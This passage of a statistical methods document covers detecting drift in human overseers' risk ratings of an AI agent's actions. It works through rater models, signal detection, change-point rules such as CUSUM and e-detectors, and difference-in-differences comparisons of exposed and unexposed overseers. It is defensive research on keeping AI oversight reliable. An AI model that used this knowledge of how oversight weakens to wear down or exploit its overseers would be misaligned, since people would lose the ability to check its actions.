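Mignemi and colleagues applied the model to data in which lay people each smelled ten odours and rated them on several scales from 0 to 100. They analysed four of these scales, each cut into five bands, for a random sample of 100 people. Discrimination rose from about 0.86 times its average level for the first odour to about 1.10 times around the eighth or ninth, then fell to 1.05. The effect of the previous odour was less certain. Some raters had large estimates of $\rho_r$, but their intervals still included zero. In a second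 application, five experts used 30 items to score videos of 30 dental students interviewing patients. Every interval for $\rho_r$ again included zero, but the data lacked the true viewing order, so they used the order in the data file instead. The model identified one expert who was less discriminating and much less consistent than the others.

Most of the improvement in fit came from allowing for peculiarities in how particular raters and questions treat particular odours. On a measure of predictive accuracy where lower is better, an earlier Rasch model scored about 11,159 on the odour data. Allowing for these peculiarities lowered the score to 9,660, and adding the effects of case order lowered it only to 9,646. An overseer may likewise find one vignette unusually alarming for personal reasons. Repeating the same vignettes solves this problem, because a constant peculiarity cancels out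 when the analyst compares an overseer's later ratings with their earlier ones.

The model is limited for monitoring over months because it holds each rater's underlying severity constant, and its shared curve cannot show one overseer's discrimination declining while the others' holds steady. Mignemi and colleagues report from preliminary simulations that individual curves would need many more items and cases. Uto's model lets severity drift but has no separate term for discrimination. Overseers could change in both severity and discrimination at once, so an analyst would have to combine the two models or check discrimination separately.

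### When all overseers move together

All of these models contain the difference between a vignette's riskiness and a rater's leniency. Adding the same constant to both leaves every predicted rating unchanged:

$$(\theta_j + c) - (\beta_r + c) = \theta_j - \beta_r .$$

Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. More data cannot solve it, so the analyst has to make an assumption about either the judgments or the use of the scale. Zupanc and Štrumbelj force the raters' biases to add up to zero, arguing that raters as a group should count as unbiased. This works well for comparing raters with one another, but poorly for detecting drift that the whole group shares.

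The example panel shows how much depends on the assumption. Any of the following accounts would fit its falls of 4 points among the exposed overseers and 1 point among the unexposed:

| What the analyst holds fixed | Change in the vignettes' risk | Change in exposed overseers' leniency | Change in unexposed overseers' leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vignettes' risk | 0 | +4 | +1 |
| The average overseer | −2.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
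| The unexposed overseers | −1 | +3 | 0 |

If the analyst assumes the average overseer did not change, the unexposed group seems to have become stricter, even though its ratings fell. The 3-point gap between the groups is the same under every assumption, which is one reason to include an unexposed group. Without one, a 4-point fall shared by all overseers would disappear completely if the biases had to add up to zero in each round.

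This also limits what we can learn from the longest study of rater stability among these sources. Zupanc and Štrumbelj analysed almost 80,000 scores that 221 raters gave to Slovenian school-leaving essays over five years. A rater's biases in different years correlated at between 0.37 and 0.55, and neither bias nor reliability visibly drifted as raters gained experience. This suggests trained people can keep their relative strictness for years. But the essays were new each year and the biases had to add up to zero, so the study could not show whether all the raters had become more lenient together.

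An analysis can treat repeated vignettes as fixed cases because at least their text stays the same. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, a study of clinical examinations, found no significant linear trend in the ordinary scores over an examination. But the researchers had also placed identical video performances among the live ones, and examiners scored these 1.3 points (6.2%) lower when they came late in the sequence than when they came early. Since the videos were the same, the change must have come from the examiners. The study found no support for an effect of the preceding performance.

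In essay marking, the counterpart is benchmark essays, which many readers score. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (Wolfe, Myford and Engelhard, 2007) examined whether linking readers through such essays would improve the detection of drift. The study counted changes in severity, accuracy and the use of particular scores as drift.

Holding the vignettes fixed assumes that their risk stays the same, but the facts behind a fixed text can change. If the log deletion really has become safer and overseers have correctly learned this, the analysis will wrongly show them becoming more lenient.

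### A moved threshold or a lost ability to tell cases apart

*Signal detection theory* is a more direct way to test whether overseers have become worse at telling safe cases from unsafe ones. It assumes that each case gives the overseer some impression of danger, and that the overseer refuses the action if this impression exceeds a *threshold*. Unsafe cases produce stronger impressions on average, but the impressions from safe and unsafe cases overlap. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

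To use the theory, an organisation needs some vignettes that it has good reason to call safe and others that it has good reason to call unsafe. The *hit rate* $H$ is the share of unsafe actions that the overseer refuses, and the *false-alarm rate* $F$ is the share of safe actions that they refuse. If impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

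where $d'$ is the sensitivity, $c$ is the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1.

Suppose an overseer at first refuses 84% of unsafe actions, and a year later only 69%. The cause could be either of these:

| | Unsafe actions refused | Safe actions refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
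|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| A year later, if the threshold has risen | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| A year later, if sensitivity has fallen | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

The hit rate is the same in both cases, so only the false alarms distinguish them. An overseer with a higher threshold refuses fewer safe actions, while one who has lost sensitivity refuses more. If safe and unsafe actions are equally common, the higher threshold raises total approvals from 50% to 62%. The loss of sensitivity leaves them at 50%, so an organisation that watched only the approval rate would miss it, even though the overseer approves about twice as many unsafe actions as before. Further training might restore lost sensitivity, but a changed threshold calls for a discussion about how much risk the organisation wants to accept.

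The estimates need a lot of answers. If half of the panel's 24 vignettes were unsafe, one overseer's hit rate in a single round would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Pooling answers from several overseers provides more data but can understate their sensitivity. If two overseers each have a sensitivity of 2, but one is strict ($c = -1$) and the other lenient ($c = 1$), their pooled answers give a sensitivity of only 1.3. So if working with the AI made some overseers stricter and others more lenient, the group's measured sensitivity would fall even if no individual's sensitivity had changed. A model that gives each overseer a separate threshold avoids this error.

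Choosing the cases is also difficult. Experts often disagree about what is safe in the close cases that make up most of the panel's set. Obvious cases have agreed answers but produce hit rates near 100%, which leave little room to see a change. An organisation would probably need a separate group of moderately difficult cases with well-supported answers.

Signal detection has the same identification problem as the Rasch models. If every case comes to seem less dangerous by the same amount, hits and false alarms change exactly as they would if the overseer had raised the threshold. The method can separate a loss of sensitivity from a general shift, but it cannot show whether the shift is in the overseer's perception of risk or tolerance for it.

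### Outside anchors and paired comparisons

An *anchor* is a fixed point that does not depend on the judgments under study. Past incidents can serve as anchors if there are enough similar ones to estimate how often harm followed. A single outcome is weak evidence of risk, since a reckless deletion may happen to cause no damage. Specialists who do not work with the AI could also rate the vignettes at the start and end. If their ratings fall as much as the overseers' do, new facts about AI agents become a more plausible explanation, although the specialists may have drifted for their own reasons.

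Anchors are also necessary when overseers leave or some vignettes become outdated. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* (Uto, 2020) describes how test designers link an old test to a new one by keeping some raters and tasks the same and holding the earlier estimates for these fixed while estimating everything else. A common rule is to keep at least five raters and five tasks, but Uto notes that it came without a justification. In drift monitoring, the overseers who stay are the people whose judgments may have changed, so fixing their leniency at its old value would wrongly attribute any drift to the new vignettes. It is safer to use repeated vignettes as the link and to replace only a few at a time.

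Paired comparisons remove the rating scale altogether but, as explained earlier, they miss a uniform rise in leniency. In the Rasch model, the overseer's leniency cancels out of the difference between two cases:

$$(\theta_j - \beta_{rt}) - (\theta_k - \beta_{rt}) = \theta_j - \theta_k .$$

The same property makes paired comparisons useful for interpreting ratings that move towards the middle of the scale. If an overseer's ratings of 80 and 20 become 65 and 35 but their paired choices remain as consistent as before, they have probably only changed how they use the numbers. If the choices also become less consistent, the overseer has probably become worse at telling the cases apart.

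A paired question can detect a uniform shift if one side of the pair has a known probability. For the hospital vignette, the overseer could judge which is more likely, serious harm to a patient from the deletion or drawing a red ball from an urn with 55 red balls and 45 white ones. An overseer whose estimate of the chance of harm falls from 60% to 50% should switch from the deletion to the urn. Relabelling the scale could not produce this switch, because the overseer never gives a number. Finding the exact point at which someone switches takes several questions with different urns, so this would be practical for only two or three vignettes in each round.

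## Detecting when an overseer's ratings changed

Rater models estimate how lenient an overseer was in each round, but they do not determine whether the estimates contain a lasting change or when it began. The *change point* is the moment when the process that produces the ratings changes. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, distinguish offline detection, which searches a finished series, from sequential detection, which runs as data arrive and should raise an alarm soon after a change.

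### Looking back or monitoring

An analyst with all 36 weeks of one overseer's ratings from the example panel can try every week as a dividing line, compare the averages before and after it, and pick the week with the largest difference relative to its standard error. For week 13, 72 ratings fall before the line and 144 after it, so the difference has a standard error of $12\sqrt{1/72 + 1/144} \approx 1.7$ points. A 4-point fall is about 2.3 standard errors.

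That would be fairly strong evidence if the analyst had chosen week 13 in advance, for example because the overseer started working with the AI then, but it is much weaker if the analyst found week 13 by searching. The largest of many chance differences is often bigger than 2 standard errors, so the threshold rises to roughly 3. Searching is still worthwhile, because an analyst who tests only week 13 could mistake a decline that began in week 5 for a change at week 13.

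An organisation that wants to act on drift needs to detect it while ratings are still being collected. A monitoring rule checks the ratings each week and either raises an alarm or continues. Its performance is measured by the *average run length*, which is the expected time until an alarm when nothing has changed, and the *detection delay*, which is the expected time from a real change to the alarm. A more sensitive rule shortens both, so it detects real changes sooner but raises false alarms more often.

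Fortunately, the exchange between them is favourable. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give a lower bound on the worst-case delay of any rule whose average run length is at least $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is large, the bound is approximately

$$\frac{\log \gamma}{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\delta^2}{2} \text{ for a shift of } \delta \text{ standard deviations in normally distributed data.}$$

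Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only a fixed number of weeks to the detection delay. Small shifts lengthen the delay much more, because halving the shift makes it about four times as long.

### The cumulative-sum rule

The standard engineering tool for detecting small, lasting shifts is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which Page introduced for industrial inspection in 1954. To apply it to one overseer, we take the average of the week's six ratings, subtract the overseer's baseline average for the same six vignettes, and divide by 4.9 points, the standard deviation of an average of six ratings. If the baseline is exact and the errors are normal, the result, $z_t$, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before any change.

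Suppose the mean then falls to $-\delta$. The evidence from one week is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable $z_t$ is after the change and before it:

$$\log \frac{f_1(z_t)}{f_0(z_t)} = -\delta z_t - \frac{\delta^2}{2} = \delta\left(-z_t - \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

If the change happened in week $j$, the evidence for it is the sum of these terms from week $j$ to now. Since nobody knows $j$, CUSUM uses the starting week that gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative. Dividing by $\delta$ and writing $k = \delta/2$ gives a rule that needs only last week's value:

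$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} - z_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0, \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t \ge h.$$

A rating half a standard deviation below the baseline adds nothing when $k = 0.5$, and anything lower adds to the total. These invented numbers show the rule at work with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$:

| Week | Difference from baseline (points) | $z_t$ | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | +1.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 14 | −4.4 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
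| 15 | +1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 16 | −6.9 | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| 17 | −2.9 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| 18 | −9.3 | −1.9 | 2.4 |
| 19 | −3.9 | −0.8 | 2.7 |
| 20 | −7.8 | −1.6 | 3.8 |
| 21 | −2.0 | −0.4 | 3.7 |
| 22 | −9.8 | −2.0 | 5.2 (alarm) |

No single week is remarkable, since a value as low as −2.0 occurs by chance about once in 44 weeks. The accumulated sum triggers the alarm. It was last zero in week 15, so week 16 is the natural estimate of when the change began.

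Quality-control tables give this one-sided rule an average run length of about 930 periods, and a delay of about 10 periods for a shift of one standard deviation. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund can check both figures. If the true fall is $\mu$ standard deviations, let $\Delta = \mu - k$ and $b = h + 1.166$. The expected time to an alarm is then about

$$\frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}.$$

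The formula gives a run length of 938 with no change ($\Delta = -0.5$) and a delay of 10.3 after a fall of one standard deviation ($\Delta = 0.5$). Both values satisfy the cruder bounds in Wang and Xie's survey, which put the run length above $e^5 \approx 148$ and the delay at 10 or more.

For one overseer, 930 weeks is almost 18 years. The panel's 4-point fall is only 0.82 standard deviations, so by the same formula it would take about 15 weeks to detect. A 12-point fall would take about three weeks.

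### Alternatives, and gradual declines

The *Shiryaev–Roberts* rule adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting weeks, where CUSUM keeps only the best one. Tuned to a fall of one standard deviation, it is

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\, e^{-z_t - 1/2}, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

From the table, $R_t$ is about 157 in week 20 and 644 in week 22. A threshold of 930 guarantees an average run length of at least 930, so an alarm set at this cautious level would not yet have sounded. In a simulation by Halme and Koivunen with equal run lengths, CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but Shiryaev–Roberts was faster when the change came later. Every rule was slowest when the change came at the start of monitoring, because the sums were still near zero. This is also when an overseer's judgment might first respond to a new AI system.

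Both rules need the analyst to name the size of the shift in advance. A *generalized likelihood-ratio* rule estimates the size as well, by fitting the best step down from every possible starting week $j$:

$$G_t = \max_j \frac{\left(\max\left(0,\, -\sum_{i=j}^{t} z_i\right)\right)^2}{2(t-j+1)}.$$

By week 22 of the table, the best fit is a fall of 1.24 standard deviations from week 16, with $G_t = 5.4$. The added flexibility slows detection. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, simulated a change from 50% to 60% in the share of ones in a binary series, with thresholds set for a run length of 500. The worst average delay was 91 observations for a CUSUM that used the exact new share and 124 for the generalized rule, which assumed only that the new share lay between 51% and 99%.

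All three rules are designed to detect a sudden step, but overseers may drift slowly. Suppose an overseer's ratings decline by 0.2 points a week for 20 weeks and then stay 4 points down. If we ignore the noise, CUSUM stays at zero until week 13, when the decline exceeds half a standard deviation. It reaches the alarm level in about week 32, compared with week 16 for a sudden 4-point fall. Shiryaev–Roberts is also slow to detect gradual drift because it uses the same weekly evidence. Lowering $k$ to 0.25 and raising $h$ to 8.5 keeps the run length about the same and brings the alarm forward to week 28.

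The generalized rule can detect a slope without a preset size, but it fits a step, so its estimated change date tends to fall somewhere in the middle of the decline. An analyst who expects slow drift can replace the step with a straight line and search over starting weeks and slopes. This search requires a lot of computation for a long series, but a negligible amount for 36 weeks.

### Sixty overseers at once

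If each of the panel's 60 overseers has a separate chart that gives a false alarm every 930 weeks on average, and their errors are independent, the panel as a whole will have one every $930/60 = 15.5$ weeks on average. Between weeks 13 and 36, the organisation should expect about 1.5 false alarms, with nearly an 80% chance of at least one, even if nobody's judgment has changed.

The simplest correction is a higher threshold. For the whole panel to average one false alarm a year, each chart needs a run length of $60 \times 52 = 3{,}120$ weeks. Siegmund's formula gives $h \approx 6.2$ for this run length, and the delay in detecting a 4-point fall rises only from 15 weeks to 18. Restoring the original run length of 930 weeks for the panel as a whole requires $h \approx 9.1$ and lengthens the delay to about 27 weeks. For most organisations, one false alarm a year looks like the better choice,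 provided that they respond to an alarm with a follow-up and not an accusation.

Organisations may also want to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported changes that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that this conflicts with ordinary monitoring, because a rule with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm even when nobody has changed. If an organisation waits for that first alarm and then reports it, its false discovery rate is 100%, however long it waited. Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting the error relative to the expected monitoring time, a measure they call *error over patience*.

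A single chart of the group average also avoids sixty separate decisions. If the ratings of all 30 exposed overseers suddenly fall by 4 points, their weekly average moves by about 4.5 times its standard error, and CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ typically raises an alarm in the second week. But the group chart doesn't show who changed, and one overseer's 12-point fall moves the average by only 0.4 points. It therefore makes sense to use the group chart for small shared falls and individual charts for large falls by individual overseers.

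### Why the tabulated run lengths fail here

The figure of 930 assumes an exact baseline and independent, normally distributed errors. Wang and Xie treat the pre-change distribution as known because earlier data are usually abundant. But the panel has only three baseline ratings from each overseer for each vignette, or two if the organisation discards the practice round.

An average of three ratings has a standard error of $12/\sqrt{3} \approx 6.9$ points, and the average across a week's set of six vignettes has an error of about 2.8 points. Worse, the same error recurs whenever those vignettes are reused. If an overseer happened to rate the hospital deletion too high in weeks 1, 5 and 9, its rating will seem to have fallen in week 13 and every four weeks after that. Widening the standard deviation to allow for the baseline error does not solve this, because that treats a repeated error as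 new each time.

Averaged over all four sets, the baseline error is about 1.4 points. If an overseer's baseline is too high by this amount, their ratings appear to have fallen by 0.29 standard deviations before any real change. According to Siegmund's formula, this cuts the run length from about 930 weeks to about 110. If the baseline is too low by the same amount, the run length is about 13,000 weeks, and real drift is much harder to detect. These errors don't balance out across the panel. Averaging the false-alarm rates over all likely baseline errors gives the 60 overseers one false alarm every three or four weeks in the long run, instead of one every 15.

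Dependence between ratings also causes false alarms. In the earlier example, the overseer's mood on a given day shifts all of that day's ratings together, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The weekly average then has a standard deviation of 6.1 points, not 4.9, and a chart that still divides by 4.9 has a run length of about 180 weeks even with an exact baseline. Moods that last for several weeks would shorten the run length further. Ratings also cannot go below 0 or above 100, so their errors are skewed near the ends of the scale and do not follow a normal distribution there.

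An analyst can simulate the actual schedule, with its repeated vignettes and estimated baselines, and use the results to choose $h$. But the simulation requires a believable model of how one overseer's errors depend on each other, and three rounds provide barely enough data to build one. Shin and colleagues make the more general point that without a well-known baseline or a large historical sample, even a valid threshold is hard to compute.

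### E-detectors

Shin and colleagues propose a method that needs no model of the errors. It uses an *e-detector*, a running score that starts at zero and never goes negative. When nothing has changed, the score's expected value whenever monitoring stops must be at most the expected number of periods until then.

To build one for a fall in ratings, divide the ratings by 100 so that each $X_t$ lies between 0 and 1. Assume that before any change, the mean of $X_t$ given all earlier ratings is at least $m$. Then, starting from $M_0 = 0$, compute

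$$M_t = (M_{t-1} + 1)\,\bigl(1 + \lambda(m - X_t)\bigr), \qquad 0 < \lambda < \frac{1}{1-m}.$$

Shin and colleagues give the version that detects rises in ratings, and replacing each rating $X$ with $1 - X$ turns it into this one, which detects falls. The limit on $\lambda$ keeps the score from becoming negative. At the highest possible rating, $X_t = 1$, the factor is $1 - \lambda(1-m)$, which must stay above zero. A larger $\lambda$ makes the score change more in response to each rating.

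A gambling story explains the formula. Every week a gambler receives one new dollar, adds it to her winnings, and bets that the next rating will be below $m$. As long as the ratings really average $m$ or more, her bets do not pay on average. Her expected wealth therefore grows by at most the dollar she receives each week:

$$\mathbb{E}[M_t \mid \text{past}] \le M_{t-1} + 1.$$

Now raise an alarm at the first time $N$ when $M_t \ge 1/\alpha$. Her wealth at the alarm is at least $1/\alpha$, and its expected value cannot exceed the expected number of dollars she has received, so

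$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \le \mathbb{E}[M_N] \le \mathbb{E}[N].$$

The average run length is therefore at least $1/\alpha$. If the alarm might never come, the expected time is infinite, so the bound still holds. Setting $1/\alpha = 930$ guarantees an average run length of at least 930 weeks. The argument does not require independence, normality or a constant spread, and the ratings can come from a different distribution each week.

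The guarantee also limits early false alarms, not just the average run length. With threshold $b$, the chance of a false alarm by week $t$ is at most $t/b$, which comes to 2.6% for one overseer over 24 weeks with a threshold of 930. Without such a limit, a rule could have an average run length of 930 weeks by alarming in week 1 for half of all unchanged overseers and in week 1,859 for the rest. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that an e-detector cannot behave this way.

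These guarantees make detection slower. If an overseer's average is 50 for every set of vignettes ($m = 0.5$) and $\lambda = 1.9$, near the upper limit of 2, each weekly average after a sudden 4-point fall multiplies the score by only about 1.076. The score is about 15 after ten weeks and takes roughly 60 weeks to reach 930, compared with 15 weeks for an ideal CUSUM. The detector assumes only that weekly averages lie between 0 and 100, and a 4-point difference is weak evidence within so wide a range.

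Updating the score after every rating detects a change sooner. Ramdas describes a clock that counts samples instead of calendar time, and 930 weeks correspond to 5,580 ratings. With a threshold of 5,580, a rough calculation gives a delay of 18 weeks. But the assumption about $m$ must then hold for each rating. After five low ratings in one sitting, the sixth must still have an expected value of at least $m$, and a mood that affects all of that day's ratings would violate this.

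### What the method still assumes about the baseline

The e-detector doesn't need a model of the errors, but the analyst still has to supply $m$. If $m$ is the overseer's average in the baseline rounds, it will be too high for about half of the panel, and the guarantee won't hold for those overseers. A cautious analyst would set $m$ two standard errors lower, but for one overseer and one weekly set that margin is 5.7 points, more than the whole 4-point fall. A better formula can't remove this limit, because three baseline rounds provide too little data to monitor one overseer reliably for small falls.

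For a group the margin is much smaller. The average baseline of 30 exposed overseers for one set has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so a margin of 1 point leaves 3 of the 4 points to detect. The wide range from 0 to 100 would again make the detector slow, but Shin and colleagues also cover data with a known limit on their spread. Suppose the analyst is confident that the group's weekly average varies no more than a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Let $u_t$ be the group's average minus the lowered baseline, in units of 1.5 points. A suitable detector is then

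$$M_t = (M_{t-1} + 1)\, e^{-2u_t - 2}.$$

After a 4-point fall, $u_t$ averages −2, so each week multiplies the score by about 7.4. Without noise, the score would be 7, 62, 465 and 3,446 in successive weeks, passing 930 in the fourth. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule again, tuned to a larger shift, but the run-length guarantee now holds even when weeks are dependent, as long as the limits on the mean and spread are met.

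Two papers from 2026 improve the method but still need baseline information. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, run detectors with many values of $\lambda$ side by side and use their weighted average, so nobody has to guess the best $\lambda$. As the required run length grows, the delay approaches the shortest any rule can achieve. Their proof of this speed assumes independent, identically distributed ratings before and after the change, and still takes $m$ as known. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes a score that is the smallest total evidence against any distribution in a collection of possible pre-change distributions, so an alarm requires strong evidence against all of them. This could protect against a wrong guess about the baseline, though a wider collection would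 probably mean a longer delay.

E-detectors can also be used to monitor many overseers at once. Dandapanthula and Ramdas give two rules for deciding which overseers to report. Suppose the organisation expects to monitor 60 overseers for at most 24 weeks and accepts 0.1 false reports on average. The stricter rule gives every overseer the same threshold, $60 \times 24 / 0.1 = 14{,}400$. If the organisation would rather limit the false discovery rate to 10%, it can report $j$ overseers once each of their scores reaches $14{,}400/j$, so ten overseers would need only 1,440 each. The overseers' ratings need not be independent, but each detector must remain valid given everyone's past ratings. In the researchers' simulations with fixed change dates, the false discovery rate rule found more real changes than a time-adjusted CUSUM, and found them sooner.

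### Estimating the change after an alarm

Once an alarm sounds, managers will want to know how large the change is. The obvious estimate is the average fall since CUSUM last stood at zero, but it is biased upwards. If the sum has been rising for $n$ weeks and now equals $S$, then the average fall over those weeks is exactly

$$k + \frac{S}{n}$$

standard deviations. In the table above this is $0.5 + 5.2/7 = 1.24$, or 6.1 points. An alarm requires $S$ to be at least 5, so every alarm that comes within ten weeks of the last zero implies an estimated fall of at least 4.9 points, whatever the truth. Even a false alarm implies more than 2.4 points. An overseer whose true fall is 4 points will often trigger the alarm during a run of unusually low ratings, and the estimate then includes that bad luck.

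Fresh ratings after the alarm remove most, but not all, of this bias. The alarm depends partly on the baseline, so overseers whose baseline was too high by chance are more likely to trigger one. Comparing fresh ratings with the same baseline keeps that error. To avoid this, the organisation can have overseers rate a few extra vignettes in the baseline rounds, leave those out of the chart, and use them only for estimation after an alarm. Even with 24 reserve vignettes, three baseline rounds and one new round would give a difference with a standard error of about 2.8 points, so it would take several rounds to tell a 4-point fall from no fall.

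The date of the change is uncertain too. In the table, week 16 fits best, but week 14 is only about 1.6 times less likely, and week 18 about 2.5 times. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) describes a way to construct a confidence set for the date. The method repeatedly simulates the alarm rule to decide which dates to keep, which lets it account for the analysis happening only because an alarm occurred. Its coverage guarantee applies to alarms that follow a real change, and an organisation cannot tell from the alarm alone whether one occurred.

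The date of a change can narrow down its possible causes without identifying one. Shin and colleagues tried their detector on eight seasons of scores by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, and it raised an alarm on 10 March 2015. They linked the team's improvement to LeBron James, who had rejoined in 2014, but that explanation came from their knowledge of basketball, not from the scores. If an overseer's ratings began to fall around week 16, the log of outside events might list an update to the AI in week 15 and new company guidance in week 16. Determining which caused the fall requires comparing the overseer with others who received the guidance but did not work with the AI.

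## Comparing overseers who work with the AI with those who do not

A change point can show when an overseer's ratings drifted, but attributing the drift to the AI requires an estimate of how the ratings would have changed without the AI. *Difference-in-differences* takes that estimate from overseers who never worked with the AI. The analyst subtracts the change in their average rating from the change in the average rating of overseers who did work with the AI, over the same period.

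### From the missing ratings to an estimate

Let $G = 1$ mark the exposed overseers and $G = 0$ the unexposed ones, and let $t_0$ and $t_1$ be times before and after exposure begins. Averaged over overseers and vignettes, the method calculates

$$\underbrace{E[Y_{t_1}(1) - Y_{t_0}(0) \mid G=1]}_{\text{change among the exposed}} - \underbrace{E[Y_{t_1}(0) - Y_{t_0}(0) \mid G=0]}_{\text{change among the unexposed}} .$$

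Adding and subtracting the exposed overseers' average counterfactual rating, $E[Y_{t_1}(0) \mid G=1]$, splits the result into two parts:

$$\underbrace{E[Y_{t_1}(1) - Y_{t_1}(0) \mid G=1]}_{\text{average induced shift}} + \underbrace{E[Y_{t_1}(0) - Y_{t_0}(0) \mid G=1] - E[Y_{t_1}(0) - Y_{t_0}(0) \mid G=0]}_{\text{how far the groups would have diverged anyway}} .$$

*Parallel trends* is the assumption that, without the AI, the average risk judgments of both groups would have changed by the same amount. If this holds, the difference between the two groups' average changes equals the average shift that the AI induced in the overseers who worked with it. The shift might differ for the other overseers if they started using the AI.

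The two groups can start at different levels. Suppose the example panel's averages were as follows:

| | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 33–36 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 48 | 44 | −4 |
| Unexposed | 52 | 51 | −1 |
| Exposed minus unexposed | −4 | −7 | −3 |

The estimate is −4 − (−1) = −3 points. Comparing the groups only in weeks 33–36 would give −7 points, but 4 points of that gap existed before anyone used the AI.

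The uncertainty has two sources. Noise in the ratings gives one overseer's change between the two windows an error of about 3.5 points. Overseers also really change by different amounts, and we can assume that these differences have a standard deviation of 4 points. Together they give a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3.5^2 + 4^2} \approx 5.3$ points, so the standard error of the estimate is

$$5.3 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{30} + \tfrac{1}{30}} \approx 1.4 .$$

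The 95% interval runs from about −5.7 to −0.3 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a trivial shift to one large enough to alter many decisions. Treating the panel's 2,880 ratings in the two windows as independent would give a standard error of only 0.9 and overstate the evidence.

The derivation also assumes that the AI had no effect before exposure began, which economists call *no anticipation*. *How Divorce Reforms Induced Married Couples to Supply More Labor* (2026) gives a formal version of both assumptions. Before exposure, the recorded outcome must be the untreated one, and every untreated outcome must follow

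$$E[Y_{it}(0)] = \alpha_i + \beta_t ,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is a constant level for each person and $\beta_t$ is a time effect that everyone shares. One overseer may always rate 20 points higher than another, but an accident in the news has to move both by the same amount. If a product demonstration in week 10 had already made the future users more relaxed, their baseline would be too low and the estimate would understate the shift. Using a baseline from before the announcement avoids this.

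### Checking for parallel trends

In *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026), the parallel trends assumption is that the gap between the groups would have stayed constant without the treatment. Researchers usually check this by plotting the gap in every round, with the last round before exposure set to zero. If the earlier points lie near zero and the later ones move away from it, the groups were changing alike until one of them began working with the AI.

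Similar earlier trends make the assumption more believable but cannot prove it, because it concerns what would have happened after week 13. For example, new guidance in week 25 could affect the two groups differently even if their earlier trends matched. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that the assumption cannot be tested when everyone starts at the same time, as the exposed overseers in the example panel do.

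The check is also weak when the baseline is short. A steady divergence of 0.125 points a week would produce the entire 3-point estimate over the 24 weeks between the two windows. Over the eight weeks from the first baseline round to the third, it would add up to only 1 point, with a standard error of at least 0.9. A conventional test would miss this divergence about four times out of five. If the organisation discards the first round as practice, the baseline covers only four weeks of change, and the test would miss the divergence even more often.

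*Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023) examined whether adopting an online medical consultation system changed antibiotic prescribing. In the year before late adopters started, their prescribing did not depart significantly from the comparison group's (0.4 items per 1,000 patients per month, interval −0.3 to 1.1). Many analysts would have stopped at that check, but the researchers also extended the small earlier difference in a straight line. The effect of adoption was then no longer significant in any later period.

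An organisation can make the same correction. If the exposed group's average had already fallen by 0.5 points relative to the unexposed group's over the eight baseline weeks, the same trend would account for a further 1.5-point fall over the next 24, leaving an induced shift of −1.5. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* generalises this idea to gaps that would have followed a straight line, a quadratic curve or a more complicated one. However, the correction also triples the noise in the baseline trend, raising the panel's standard error from 1.4 to at least 3.2 points. With only three baseline rounds, the corrected estimate would be nearly useless, so lengthening the baseline would help more than refining the formula.

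### Why the groups might diverge anyway

People rarely end up working with an AI by chance. Enthusiasts volunteer, or a manager gives the agent to overseers who seem too cautious. A permanent difference in outlook cancels out when the two groups' changes are compared, but the estimate will be wrong if that outlook also affects how ratings change. Volunteers, for example, might already have been growing more relaxed about AI and would have continued to without the agent.

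Matching can make the two groups of overseers more comparable. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor, points out that matching on observable differences before adoption makes it more plausible that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the tool. An organisation could match overseers on role, experience, baseline ratings and earlier opinions of AI, but not on traits it never recorded.

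Selecting overseers by their ratings causes a different error. Suppose a manager gives the AI to the 30 overseers with the highest averages in weeks 9–12. Some of them really are more cautious, but others happened to give unusually high ratings that month, and their next ratings will tend to be lower. If true averages vary between overseers with a standard deviation of 10 points, this effect produces an estimate of about −0.9 points even when nobody has changed. Taking the baseline from a round not used for the selection avoids this error.

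The choice of scale also matters when the groups start far apart. Suppose the unexposed group's average falls from 20 to 10. If the trends are parallel in points, the exposed group's average should fall from 40 to 30, but if they are parallel in proportions, it should fall from 40 to 20. The choice matters much less when the groups have similar baselines.

#### Conversations between the groups

Overseers talk to each other. If exposed colleagues often mention that the agent checks for a backup first, an unexposed overseer may start to rate log deletions as less risky without ever using the agent. This *spillover* makes the AI's effect look smaller than it is. If it explains the whole 1-point fall among the unexposed, the induced shift is −4 points rather than −3.

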